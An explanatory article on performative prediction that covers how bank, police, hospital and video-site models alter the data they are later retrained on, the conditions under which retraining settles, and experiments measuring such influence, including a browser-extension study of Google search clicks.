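# Feedback loops between models that predict human behaviour and the data they learn from

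## How predictions about people come back as training data

In a machine learning feedback loop, a model's predictions affect the data that the model, or its successor, later learns from. Such loops arise when organisations act on predictions about people. Banks price loans by the predicted risk of default, police forces send patrols where software forecasts crime, and video sites promote what they expect a visitor to watch. These actions change what people do or what is recorded about them, so the next version of the model learns from data that the earlier version helped to produce.

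A predictive model is a rule that uses known facts about a case, called features, to estimate something unknown, called the outcome. Developers train the model on past cases whose outcomes are known. During training, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the average error, or loss, as small as possible. If a model gives a borrower a 20% chance of default, the error is 80 percentage points if the borrower defaults and 20 if the borrower repays. Deployment means using the model on new cases, and retraining means repeating the training with newer records, usually because the old model has become less accurate. The standard theory assumes that the data come from a fixed source that the predictions don't affect, which is reasonable for weather forecasts but often false for predictions about people.

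### Once round the loop at a bank

A prediction is performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), the paper that named the field, gives the usual example of a bank that estimates the risk of default and sets interest rates accordingly.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bank has trained its model on old loans, most of them at similar rates. A woman with an irregular income applies, and the model puts her risk of default at 20%, well above the average. The bank lends to her anyway but charges a higher rate to cover the expected loss. The higher payments leave her less to spare in a bad month, which raises her real chance of default to 23%. Whether she pays or defaults, the bank records the result with her features. After many such loans, the retrained model predicts a 23% risk for the next applicant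 with an irregular income, before the bank has set that applicant's rate.

The first model correctly identified her as a risky customer but underestimated her chance of default, because it had learned from loans on easier terms. In the record, a default caused by the higher rate looks the same as one that would have happened at any rate. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this part of the problem might be fixed by giving the model the interest rate as an input, so that it predicts default at a given rate.

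*Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) examines how much interest rates affect default. A Mexican bank randomly assigned 144,000 existing cardholders to annual rates between 15% and 45% for 26 months. The card was aimed at people with little or no credit history, and about 19% of the borrowers defaulted during the experiment. Cutting the rate from 45% to 15% lowered default by 2.5 percentage points, while regulators at the central bank had predicted a drop of 8.6 points. The cut had no effect on default among the newest borrowers, who defaulted most.

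So the link between interest rates and default exists, but in this population it is much weaker than in the textbook account. The experiment covers only the step from rate to default, not the retraining that would close the loop. For modelling other kinds of loan, its most useful finding may be that losing 1,000 pesos over 18 months was associated with a rise in default of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points, whether the borrower lost it to interest, higher minimum payments or unemployment. The loop could therefore be stronger for loans whose cost takes a larger share of the borrower's income.

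A model's predictions also depend on when its training data were collected. Doubling the minimum monthly payment raised the default rate by 0.8 percentage points during the experiment but lowered it by one percentage point afterwards, plausibly because borrowers had run up less debt. If a bank retrained its model only on the early records, the model would predict that higher minimum payments increase defaults and miss the later decrease.

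### Predictions that fulfil or defeat themselves

The bank's forecast is a mild case of a self-fulfilling prediction, one that makes itself more likely to come true. The phrase goes back to the sociologist Robert Merton, whose *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) describes a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear a rumour of insolvency and rush to withdraw their money. By contrast, he noted, predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. In a footnote, Merton described the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", now usually called a self-defeating prediction, which changes behaviour in a way that prevents it from coming true.

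Merton also pointed out that the prophet will cite the outcome as proof of having been right from the start. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, includes this mistake in the definition. Someone acts on a belief and so makes it true, while at least some of those involved think the belief merely reflected an existing fact. Telling the two apart requires knowing what would have happened under a different belief. Would a pupil have done worse if the teacher had believed the pupil to be mediocre? Would a loan applicant have repaid if the bank had thought her safe and charged her less? Ordinary retraining takes the outcomes as given and does not test these alternatives, so each round repeats the prophet's mistake.

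A feedback loop can make a prediction more or less likely to come true, depending on how people act on it. Fybish and Susnjak (2025) contrast two hospital models in *When Predictions Shape Reality*. One estimates the chance that a discharged patient will soon be readmitted. A high score leads to follow-up care, which may keep the patient at home, so the model can look wrong because it helped. The other estimates the chance of death. A high score may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies as predicted.

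The table sets out the main routes by which a model alters its own data.

| Route | Example | Does the loop fulfil or defeat the prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| People's outcomes change | A bank charges a risky borrower more, and the larger payments make default likelier | Fulfils it here; defeats it where a warning brings help, as with hospital readmission |
| People change their features to get a better score | Loan customers alter their payment patterns to suit the model | Tends to defeat it, because the features no longer indicate what they once did |
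| The record holds only some outcomes | Police register crime where they patrol, and they patrol where the model forecasts crime | Tends to fulfil it in the record, whatever the true crime rate |
| People choose from what a system shows them | A site predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, so the visitor is more likely to watch | Tends to fulfil it |
| The model sways the people who label or correct its data | A reviewer sees the model's proposed label first and lets a doubtful one stand | Tends to fulfil it, because the label then agrees with the prediction |

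One system can affect its training data by several routes at once, sometimes with opposite effects. Patrols add to the recorded crime in a district, but as Perdomo and colleagues observe, they may also deter crime there. Selective recording, in which a model's decisions determine which outcomes are observed, does not always fulfil a prediction in the strict sense. When a bank turns away an applicant who was predicted to default, the prediction is never tested.

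Much of this draws on *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023), which sorts loops by where a decision re-enters the system. The paper distinguishes a change in the person from a change in what the model can measure. A shift in a reader's political views after months of recommended articles is a change in the person. In an example from Kehrenberg and colleagues, a family buys books because a model of school success counts the books in the house, which may change only the number the model measures.

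Pagan and colleagues also describe people dropping out of the data. If a voice assistant understands non-native speakers badly, some of them stop using it. The new recordings then come mostly from native speakers, and the next model may serve the remaining non-native speakers even worse. Developers may not notice the problem because the users who would have complained about it have left.

None of their five types is specific to labellers, and the reviewer in the table is hypothetical. The loop in the bank example, where a decision changes the outcome itself, had the fewest papers, with only one of the 24 they reviewed. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), which repeats the classification with 27 papers, lists three under that loop.

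### Drift from the model and drift from the world

Drift is any change over time in the data a model receives. Some drift has causes unrelated to the model, such as ageing populations, rising prices and factory closures, and its effects can be large. Among the Mexican borrowers in formal employment, 43% lost a job, and a job loss raised the chance of default by 7.6 percentage points over the next eighteen months, about seven times the effect of the thirty-point change in interest rates over the same period. A lender that sees defaults rise after introducing a new model should check the local labour market before concluding that the model is responsible.

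Fybish and Susnjak use hospital examples to illustrate two forms of drift that a model can cause. A system for sorting emergency patients may change who arrives and when, while a given set of symptoms still points to the same illness. A successful readmission model causes a more awkward form of drift by changing what the features predict. Patients with the warning signs used to be readmitted, but many no longer are because they receive follow-up care.

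Drift caused by outside events and drift caused by the model itself can look alike in the data, and the routine response to both is to retrain. After a recession, retraining brings the model up to date until the economy changes again. But if the model caused the shift, deploying its replacement may cause another. Perdomo and colleagues study only model-caused drift, assuming that the deployed model alone determines the data, and ask when repeated retraining reaches a model that further retraining would leave unchanged. In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) doubt that such a stable model is the right goal. They draw on applied work in government, where a prosecutor's office that ranks cases by score also changes which witnesses its staff interview and what evidence they analyse. They see drift as a permanent condition of such systems that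 institutions have to keep managing.

### An old question in economics

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that economic forecasting could not succeed with the tools of theory and statistics alone, because an authoritative public forecast would cause activity that changed the outcome it predicted. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) begins its history of the subject with this argument.

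Forecasters in 1929 may have worried that their predictions would affect the markets. In *Forecasting the Depression*, Fair, Shapiro and Dominguez (1986) retell a story that an economist at the Harvard Economic Service suppressed a gloomy forecast that summer for this reason. They found only mild support for the story in the data, and the service had printed warnings of recession that spring.

Grunberg and Modigliani answered Morgenstern in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon did so the same year, writing about election forecasts. Let p be the published forecast of a candidate's share of the vote, between 0 and 1, and let R(p) be the share the candidate gets after voters have read the forecast. The forecast is correct if R(p) = p. Since R(p) is also between 0 and 1, the gap R(p) − p is zero or above when p = 0 and zero or below when p = 1. If R has no sudden jumps,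 the gap must be zero for some value of p, and a forecast of that value comes true after publication.

Suppose the candidate would get 40% of the vote if the forecast were zero, and every ten points of forecast support add two points of real support. A forecast of 60% would then be wrong, because the candidate would get 52%, but a forecast of 50% would be right. Suppose instead that supporters grow complacent and stay at home if the forecast exceeds 50%, so the candidate gets 60% after any forecast up to 50% and 40% after any higher one. Every forecast is then wrong, because the result drops abruptly from 60% to 40% instead of changing gradually with the forecast.

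The theorem shows that a correct forecast exists, but not how to find one. There may be several correct forecasts. When a bank run is possible, for example, forecasts of calm and of collapse could each come true. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that to find a correct forecast, the forecasters would have to know R, including how far the public will believe them, and may never learn it. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) finds that, in markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

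The basic theory of statistics and machine learning continued to assume that predictions could not affect the source of the data until the first version of Perdomo and colleagues' paper appeared in 2020. By then the problem had changed. Grunberg and Modigliani considered a single public forecast for a whole market, whereas a bank's model makes a separate prediction for each customer, and these predictions can change customers' features as well as their outcomes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner add that a machine-learning model may be too simple to predict perfectly even when its predictions are kept private, so a model that retraining leaves unchanged does not necessarily have the lowest error.

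### What an explanation can reveal

People who work with a model often know things about its data that the data do not contain. An explanation gives them a chance to use that knowledge. Here, "explanation" means an account of which inputs a model relied on for a prediction, such as highlighted words in a document, highlighted regions of an image, or a ranked list of the facts behind a credit score.

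The bank's retrained model might use the interest rate on each applicant's previous loan, and the explanation for one refusal might rank this rate as the most important factor, above income. A loan officer may remember that the bank set the rate using an older model's score, so part of the evidence against the applicant is the bank's own earlier prediction. The training data include the rate but not the reason for it, so the model has no way to adjust for it. A police analyst might likewise suspect that earlier predictions influenced a forecast based mainly on last year's recorded incidents in a heavily patrolled district. This is one reason for interest in explanatory interactive learning, in which people correct a model's explanations and developers use the corrections to change the model.

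Such a suspicion is only a reason to investigate further. De Unánue and Sobrino warn against inferring cause and effect from a feature's importance. In the loan officer's case, a high previous rate may have pushed the borrower towards default, or it may have reflected a real risk that remains. They also cite work by Amarasinghe and colleagues in which explanation methods that looked useful in simplified tests failed to help in realistic ones.

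Another limit is that an explanation of the model's predictions covers only its inputs. If the bank never gives the model the interest rate, the explanation will list income and job history, and nothing on the list will look odd. It will not show that the rate caused some of the defaults in the training data.

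## Working out whether retraining will settle

In the earlier example, the bank's first model predicted a 20% risk of default and its retrained model predicted 23%, so the bank charges the next such borrower even more. Whether the predictions settle depends on how strongly defaults respond to them. If each extra point of predicted risk adds 0.3 points of real risk, the next two models predict 23.9% and 24.2%, and the predictions settle near 24.3%. If each extra point adds 1.2 points, the next three models predict 26.6%, 30.9% and 36.1%, and the predictions keep rising, with each increase larger than the last.

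A real model uses many features, and deploying it can change those features as well as the outcomes. The theory of performative prediction extends the same reasoning to this case.

### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues represent a model by its parameters θ, the numbers set during training. The distribution map, D, gives the data D(θ) that would result from deploying the model θ. For a bank that sets its rates with the model, D(θ) covers the applicants' features and the repayments that follow. The bank does not know the whole map, and it can collect data from D(θ) only by deploying θ.

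Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss of model θ on a single case z. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that it produces itself:

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ)

The model appears twice in this formula, once as the source of the predictions and once as a cause of the data. Retraining ignores the second role. It takes the data from the current model, θₜ, as given and picks whichever model fits them best:

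θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θₜ)

A stable model is one that retraining leaves unchanged. The optimal model is the one with the lowest performative risk. To check whether a model is stable, a bank can deploy it, collect the resulting data and look for a model that fits them better. Checking whether it is optimal is much harder, because the bank would have to judge each alternative model on the data that model would produce, and those data do not exist until the bank deploys that model.

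### A condition for settling

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues depends on three quantities:

- **Sensitivity, ε**, is how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit. The distance between two datasets is the smallest average shift that would turn one into the other, which mathematicians call the earth mover's distance.
- **Smoothness, β**, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when a data point or a parameter changes. The slope here is the rate at which the loss rises or falls as the parameters change.
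- **Strong convexity, γ**, is the least amount by which the loss curves upward as the parameters change. A large γ means a steep-sided valley with a clearly defined lowest point.

If εβ/γ is below 1, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point.

To see why, imagine two banks that deploy different models and then retrain, each on its own data. By the definition of sensitivity, their datasets differ by at most ε times the distance between the models. The first bank's new model minimises the loss on its own data, so the slope of the loss there is zero. On the second bank's data, the slope at that same model may not be zero, but smoothness limits it to β times the difference between the datasets. The second bank's loss curves upward at a rate of at least γ, so the distance to its minimum is at most that slope divided by γ. The two new models are therefore at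 most εβ/γ times as far apart as the old ones were. When this factor is below 1, each round brings the models closer together. If one bank already has the stable model, retraining leaves that model unchanged and moves the other bank's model towards it.

The size of the factor determines how long retraining takes to settle. With a factor of 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance to the stable model to about a thousandth. With a factor of 0.9, the same reduction takes 66 rounds, or more than sixteen years for a bank that retrains every quarter. These figures assume unlimited data in each round. With finite samples, the theory guarantees only that the models come close to the stable one and stay near it.

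Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to settle if any one of the conditions does not hold. For instance, if the loss is linear in θ, retraining can make θ jump between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly the data respond to the model.

In their simplest example, retraining fails because people's reactions change abruptly at a threshold. The model predicts a single number between 0 and 1. If the prediction is ½ or more, the outcome is 0, and if it is below ½, the outcome is 1. This could represent a traffic forecast, where drivers avoid a road with a predicted jam and crowd onto one predicted to be clear. After a forecast of 1, the data contain only zeros, so the retrained model predicts 0. The data then contain only ones, and the next model predicts 1. The forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 forever, each with the maximum squared error of 1. The optimal forecast is ½, with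 an error of 0.25, but retraining would immediately move the model from ½ to 0, because the outcome after a forecast of ½ is 0.

### A coin that responds to its forecast

In a second example from the same paper, the stable model and the optimal model both exist but differ. A coin has a feature x, which is either +1 or −1. The model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θx, and the true probability of heads is ½ + μx + εθx. Here μ sets the part of the coin's bias that doesn't depend on the model, and ε is the strength of the feedback. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0.

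With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, a coin with x = +1 lands heads 60% of the time before anyone makes a forecast, so the first model learns θ = 0.10. Deploying that model raises the frequency of heads to 63%, so the second model learns 0.13. The third learns 0.139, and the sequence settles at μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.143. The factor in this example is 0.3, so each round removes 70% of the remaining distance to that value.

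The performative risk is ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.25. The table compares the three models, splitting the expected loss into the part that comes from the coin's randomness and the part that comes from forecasting the wrong probability.

| Model | θ | Forecast of heads when x = +1 | Actual frequency of heads | Loss from randomness | Loss from a wrong forecast | Expected loss |
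|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 60% | 63% | 0.233 | 0.001 | 0.234 |
| Stable | 0.143 | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 | 0 | 0.230 |
| Optimal | 0.25 | 75% | 67.5% | 0.219 | 0.006 | 0.225 |

The stable model is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match the frequencies that follow. The optimal model is not calibrated, since it forecasts 75% when heads comes up 67.5% of the time, but it has the lowest error of the three because its exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. In lending, the optimal model would overstate the risk of risky customers and push more of them into default. A model can therefore achieve the lowest error by changing people's behaviour rather than by estimating it better. A later section covers systems that learn to do this without being programmed to.

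Ordinary retraining does not exploit this. If someone deployed the optimal model and then retrained, θ would fall from 0.25 to 0.175 and then to 0.153, back towards the stable value of 0.143. In a self-defeating loop, the optimal model is instead more cautious than the stable one. With ε = −0.3, the stable model forecasts 57.7% for x = +1 and the optimal one 56.3%, because a bolder forecast would move the coin's odds back towards 50:50.

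Hardt (2026) shows in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that the record of retraining can reveal how strong the feedback is. In the coin example, the step from 0.13 to 0.139 is 0.3 times the step from 0.10 to 0.13, so the feedback strength is 0.3. Subtracting the feedback from the second model gives 0.13 − 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.10, the part of the bias that does not depend on the model. Dividing that by 1 − 0.3 gives the stable model, about 0.143, without further retraining. The method assumes that outcomes respond linearly to the prediction and that nothing else changes between rounds. If the economy also shifts between rounds, the ratio of the steps reflects both the shift and the feedback, which is one reason to test for feedback directly, as the next section describes.

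### When a stable model is worth having

When feedback is weak, the stable and optimal models are close together and perform almost equally well. In the coin example with ε = 0.05, they are at 0.105 and 0.111, and their expected losses differ by 0.00003. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that when the loss is γ-strongly convex, any stable model is within 2Lε/γ of any optimal one, where L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit.

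However, this guarantee can be too weak to be useful. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) describes a problem in which the only stable model is the worst one available. In a version with simple numbers, θ lies between −10 and 10, deploying the model sets the data point z to 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. Each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so the models converge to zero. But the performative risk is −0.25θ², and lower is better, so zero is the worst choice in the range and the two extremes, each with a risk of −25, are the best. The bound on the distance is 15, which rules nothing out because no model in the range is more than 10 from zero. The loss function is artificial, but it satisfies every condition of the convergence theorem, so those conditions alone cannot guarantee a good result.

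Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to a person in an echo chamber, whose opinions seem sound when tested only on people who share them. An auditor can conclude that a bank's model is stable if it has stopped changing and its predictions match the bank's latest data. But a different model that led the bank to charge everyone less might have resulted in fewer defaults and a lower error, and the bank's records would not show this.

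When the factor εβ/γ is at most ½, rather than only below 1, the performative risk has a single valley, so a search that moves downhill in small steps will find the optimal model. This also requires, roughly, that a compromise between two models does not produce worse data than a blend of the data from each. For some kinds of response, the limit on feedback does not apply. One example is an election forecast in which a large predicted margin keeps voters at home and the real margin changes in proportion to the model's parameters. With squared error, the performative risk then has a single valley however strongly voters react.

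Miller and colleagues propose finding the optimal model by first estimating how the data respond to different models, then choosing the model that would do best on the predicted response. The result can only be as good as the estimate. As in the coin example, a model chosen this way may also gain accuracy by pushing people towards extremes.

### Applicants who adapt to the score

The feedback described so far changes outcomes, but people may also change their features to get a better score. Researchers call this setting strategic classification. The bank moves first by deploying a model, and applicants then adjust whatever features they can. The optimal model is the one that does best after applicants have adjusted to it.

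Perdomo and colleagues simulated this using the credit records of 18,357 people from a public dataset, 45% of whom had defaulted. Simulated applicants could change three of the ten features: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many property loans they held. Applicants wanted a lower predicted risk, but changing a feature carried a penalty that rose with the square of the change. Under these assumptions, each applicant shifted a feature by ε times the weight the model gave it. Age, the other features and the outcomes stayed fixed, so closing a credit line improved an applicant's score without making the applicant any more likely to repay.

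Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small but did not settle when it was large. In a smaller version with two features, weak feedback led to a stable model close to the optimal one, while strong feedback made the models swing back and forth.

The theorem's condition turned out to be stricter than necessary. With the settings used in the experiment, the theorem guarantees convergence only when ε is below about 0.02, and only one of the tested values, 0.01, met that condition. The authors also tested a procedure that moves the model a single small step in each round instead of retraining it fully. It settled for small values of ε too, although none of the tested values met the theoretical condition for that procedure. A factor above 1 is therefore a reason to watch a system closely, but it does not show that retraining will fail.

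The experiment uses real credit records but simulates how applicants react. Every applicant knows the model, responds at once and follows the same formula. The experiment shows what retraining does if people behave this way, but not how strongly real borrowers react to a credit model.

### What the model does not affect

Some of the data usually come from people the model has not influenced, which makes retraining more likely to settle than in the original theory, where the deployed model alone determines the data. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) treats the data in each round as a mixture. A share α comes from a source that the model does not affect, and the rest respond to the model as before. The factor then shrinks to (1 − α)εβ/γ. If a quarter of the data are unaffected, a factor of 1.2, which is too high for the theorem to apply, falls to 0.9 and retraining settles.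 The guarantee depends on the smallest unaffected share in any round, so a bank that had unaffected data in some years and none in others could not rely on it.

The bank can obtain such data from a holdout set, a group of people for whom it deliberately does not use the predictions. But a model retrained on data from both groups settles on a fit to the mixture, which may fit neither group. Suppose that a quarter of the coins in the earlier example are unaffected by the forecast. For x = +1, retraining then settles at a forecast of 62.9%, while the affected coins come up heads 63.9% of the time and the unaffected coins 60%.

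The unaffected data may also change for reasons unrelated to the model's predictions, such as a recession, which moves the stable model from round to round. Lee and Zrnic measure the extra loss that retraining accumulates compared with each round's stable model, and show that the total depends on how far the stable model moves. They test this on records of 30,000 credit card customers, again using a formula for how people respond. A larger share of unaffected data reduced the extra loss when the unaffected group stayed the same throughout, but increased it when that group changed at random in every round, because each model had then learned from conditions that no longer held.

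Hardt makes a related argument about outcomes that depend partly on the prediction and partly on something fixed, such as the quality of a video. Suppose a video's real watch time is a weighted average, with 90% of the weight on its predicted watch time, because the site promotes what it expects people to watch, and 10% on its quality. Each round of retraining then leaves 90% of the previous round's error, so after 22 rounds about a tenth of the original error remains, and the predictions converge to quality.

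If the feedback is stronger still, so that plain retraining would make the predictions keep growing, the site can add a penalty for large predictions. A strong enough penalty makes retraining settle, but on predictions of the wrong size. If the feedback is equally strong for every video, the predictions still rank the videos by quality, which may be all the site needs. If some videos gain more from promotion than others, even the ranking may be wrong. A bank that sets interest rates from the predicted probability needs the size to be right as well as the ranking.

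### Beyond the threshold

If the factor is above 1 and no unaffected data are available, a stable model may still exist, but finding it can be extremely hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the factor is even slightly above 1, finding a stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, a problem for which computer scientists do not expect to find an efficient method. When people react with sudden jumps, as in the traffic example, there may be no stable model.

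*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids both obstacles by using several models instead of one. For each person, the institution picks a model at random from a collection and uses its prediction. The collection is stable if no single replacement model would have done noticeably better on all the resulting data. Farina and Perdomo prove, without any assumption about how people respond, that a large family of ordinary learning methods produces such a collection. These are the "no-regret" methods, whose average loss over time comes close to that of the best fixed model in hindsight. The institution gets a stable collection by keeping every model the method has deployed and picking among them with equal probability.

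With a suitable loss, retraining is a no-regret method if it uses all past data instead of only the latest. In the traffic example, the forecasts then run 1, 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43 and approach ½, the optimal forecast. Keeping the older data is therefore a simple remedy to try when a model swings back and forth between rounds. The road still alternates between jammed and clear, though, and a forecast that stays near ½ gives little indication of which will come next.

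The number of models the institution has to deploy is a practical difficulty. A large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of records a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. In a second paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo give a method that needs roughly d × log(1/tolerance) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and the tolerance is how far from perfectly stable the collection may be. For ten parameters and a tolerance of 0.001, this is about 70 deployments, ignoring constants, while the earlier approach could need between a thousand and a million. The method suits small models because the number of deployments grows with the number of parameters. The paper also shows that when the factor is at most 1, averaging the parameters of all the models in the collection gives a single stable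 model.

Random selection has a drawback that these proofs don't account for. Two applicants with identical records may get different scores because the bank randomly picked different models for them, and the bank could find that hard to justify to a customer or a regulator.

Choosing forecasts at random can also make public forecasts correct on average, even when people react abruptly to them. Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem required people's reactions to change gradually with the forecast. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, drops this requirement for forecasts that influence outcomes but not features. He proves that a forecaster can always find calibrated predictions, about as efficiently as if the forecasts had no influence. In the earlier election, the result drops from 60% to 40% once the forecast passes 50%. A forecaster who announces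 either 50% or slightly more, with equal probability, will be right on average over many such elections, although each forecast will miss by about ten points.

Perdomo also shows that such a guarantee may be worth little. In his example, an event happens with a probability one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it if the forecast is higher. A mix of forecasts of 50% and very slightly more is calibrated on average, and the event happens about half the time. Someone checking the forecasts against the results could easily conclude that the forecasts had no influence on events. Yet their expected squared error is 0.25, the same as for guessing. A forecast of 0% or 100% would have an error of only 0.01, because the event would then happen 1% or 99% of the time, respectively.

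The two accurate forecasts lead to opposite outcomes. If the event is that a pupil graduates, a forecast of 0% makes failure almost certain and a forecast of 100% makes success almost certain, yet both score equally on accuracy. A school would have to decide which outcome it wants before it could choose between them. Perdomo suggests building such goals into the loss, for example by rewarding a model for good outcomes as well as for correct predictions.

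### Assumptions that real systems break

Many institutions act on a cutoff. A doctor might treat patients whose risk exceeds a set level, or a school might help pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a set level. Farina and Perdomo cite evidence from public schools in Wisconsin that the chance of graduating jumps at such a cutoff, and elsewhere they call the standard restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice". Their argument is persuasive for an individual pupil near the cutoff, because a tiny change in the score can decide whether that pupil gets help. It is less clear that the argument holds for the data as a whole. If pupils' scores are well spread out, a slight change in the model moves only a few of them across the cutoff, so the overall data change gradually. The jump becomes serious when many people share a score, as they do when a bank sorts its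 applicants into a handful of risk bands.

Strong convexity fails for neural networks, in which many different settings of the parameters give the same predictions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) addresses this by measuring how the data respond to a model's predictions instead of its parameters. This suits most cases in this field, since a borrower, for example, reacts to an interest rate and not to the model's parameters. Common losses such as squared error are strongly convex in the predictions, and the paper proves that retraining a neural network converges, though only to the neighbourhood of a stable model. The proof requires a stricter limit on how the data can change. In particular, a new model must not give rise to kinds of cases that never occurred under the old one. This may hold when users lightly edit a rejected social media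 post and resubmit it, which is the paper's example, but it is doubtful when fraudsters invent a new trick to get past a filter.

The original theory also assumes that deploying the same model twice, years apart, would produce the same data. The Mexican credit card experiment suggests this assumption can fail, since higher minimum payments first raised defaults and later lowered them. But Farina and Perdomo extend the guarantee for random collections of models to data that depend on the whole history of deployed models. They also extend it to markets in which several institutions deploy models at once, as when rival navigation apps jointly shape the traffic that each of them predicts. Similarly, if a bank's customers also borrow elsewhere, its data may shift because a competitor has retrained, even though its own model has not changed.

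## Testing whether a deployed model is changing behaviour

When defaults rise after a bank deploys a new model, the bank cannot tell from the rise alone whether the model or an outside event caused it. To find out, it has to compare what happened with what would have happened under different predictions. The most reliable way to do this is to vary the predictions at random. If the bank cannot do that, it can sometimes use accidental variation in its past records instead.

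### Why a drift alarm cannot name the cause

Many organisations run software that alerts them to drift, meaning that recent data differ from older data. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, point out that the usual definition of drift doesn't specify which part of the underlying process changed. In one of their examples, sicker patients are both more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If the mix of mild and severe cases changes, the link between treatment and recovery changes in the data, even though the treatment works as well as before. A hospital that doesn't record severity can't tell from its records alone that the treatment's effect is unchanged.

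The recorded data can change even when people's behaviour has not. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because subscribers listen less, or because an error in combining two database tables fills their listening counts with zeros. More subscribers will leave in the first case but not in the second.

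Assuming the wrong cause for an alarm can produce a worse estimate of accuracy than ignoring the alarm. Leest and colleagues estimated the service's current accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, using one method that assumes subscribers have changed and another that assumes a recording fault. When behaviour had changed, the first method was off by 0.01 and the second by 0.41. When the tables had failed to join, the first was off by 0.16 and the second by 0.05. Assuming that accuracy had stayed the same gave errors of 0.12 in the first case and 0.09 in the second, both smaller than the error from the wrong method.

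A deployed model is another possible cause of changes in the data, and some alarms miss its effect. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) tested two standard alarms on simulated data with a self-fulfilling loop. ADWIN, applied to the features, detected all but the weakest loops when paired with a fixed cutoff rule, but it would also have responded to an outside change. DDM, which monitors the model's error rate, never detected the loop because the loop reduced errors.

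A model that has settled causes no further drift, so neither kind of alarm has anything to detect. In the earlier coin example, the stable forecast keeps the frequency of heads 4.3 percentage points higher than it would be without the forecast, but the distribution of the data stays constant.

### Measuring influence by experiment

If a bank picks at random which of two models sets each customer's rate, a recession hits both groups alike. Any difference in defaults too large to be chance then comes from the models. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, build on this kind of comparison to measure how much a firm can change people's behaviour. Let z(u) be the data on person u as things stand, and let z_f(u) be the data if the firm took some action f, such as deploying a different model. The firm's performative power is:

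P = the largest value, over all actions f open to the firm, of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

The average covers everyone in the chosen population. Performative power is the total movement the firm could bring about, whereas sensitivity is measured per unit of change in the model. The investigator has to choose the population, the actions and the distance. For a video site, the population could be viewers, with distance measured as the change in minutes they spend on one genre. It could also be the people who make videos, with distance measured as the change in what they produce.

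Because performative power, P, is the largest effect the firm could have, the measured effect of any single action is a lower bound on it. An investigator therefore needs to test only one plausible change, and doesn't need to know how the firm's algorithm works or the boundaries of its market. Hardt and colleagues also prove that a firm with little performative power can do almost no better than train on its current data. They distinguish power from harm, since a firm may be able to change people's behaviour a lot without hurting them.

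### The Powermeter experiment

A dispute about web search prompted the first attempt to measure performative power in practice. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) set out to measure how many clicks arranging results in this way could redirect. They had no access to Google's algorithm, so they altered the results page inside the user's browser.

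The researchers' Chrome extension, Powermeter, hid each search results page for about 40 milliseconds, then displayed it in one of seven layouts picked at random. One layout left the page unchanged. Three swapped two of the top three ordinary results, two hid adverts or shopping boxes, and one combined hiding with a swap. If someone reloaded the page or repeated a search, the extension kept the same layout. It recorded the position of each click but not the search terms or the sites visited.

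Between September 2023 and January 2024, the extension recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 people (about 57,000 searches by the paper's count). The researchers dropped each person's first four days, when awareness of the study might have affected behaviour, and removed pages that the extension could not read reliably. That left 45,625 clicks, 98.9% of them on Google.

| Change to Google's results page | Result affected | Share of its clicks lost |
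|---|---|---|
| Moved down one place | First | 42% |
| Moved down two places | First | More than 50% |
| Moved down one place | Second | 39% |
| Shopping box added | First | 23% |
| Adverts and shopping box added | First | 44% |
| Shopping box added and result moved down one place | First | 53% |
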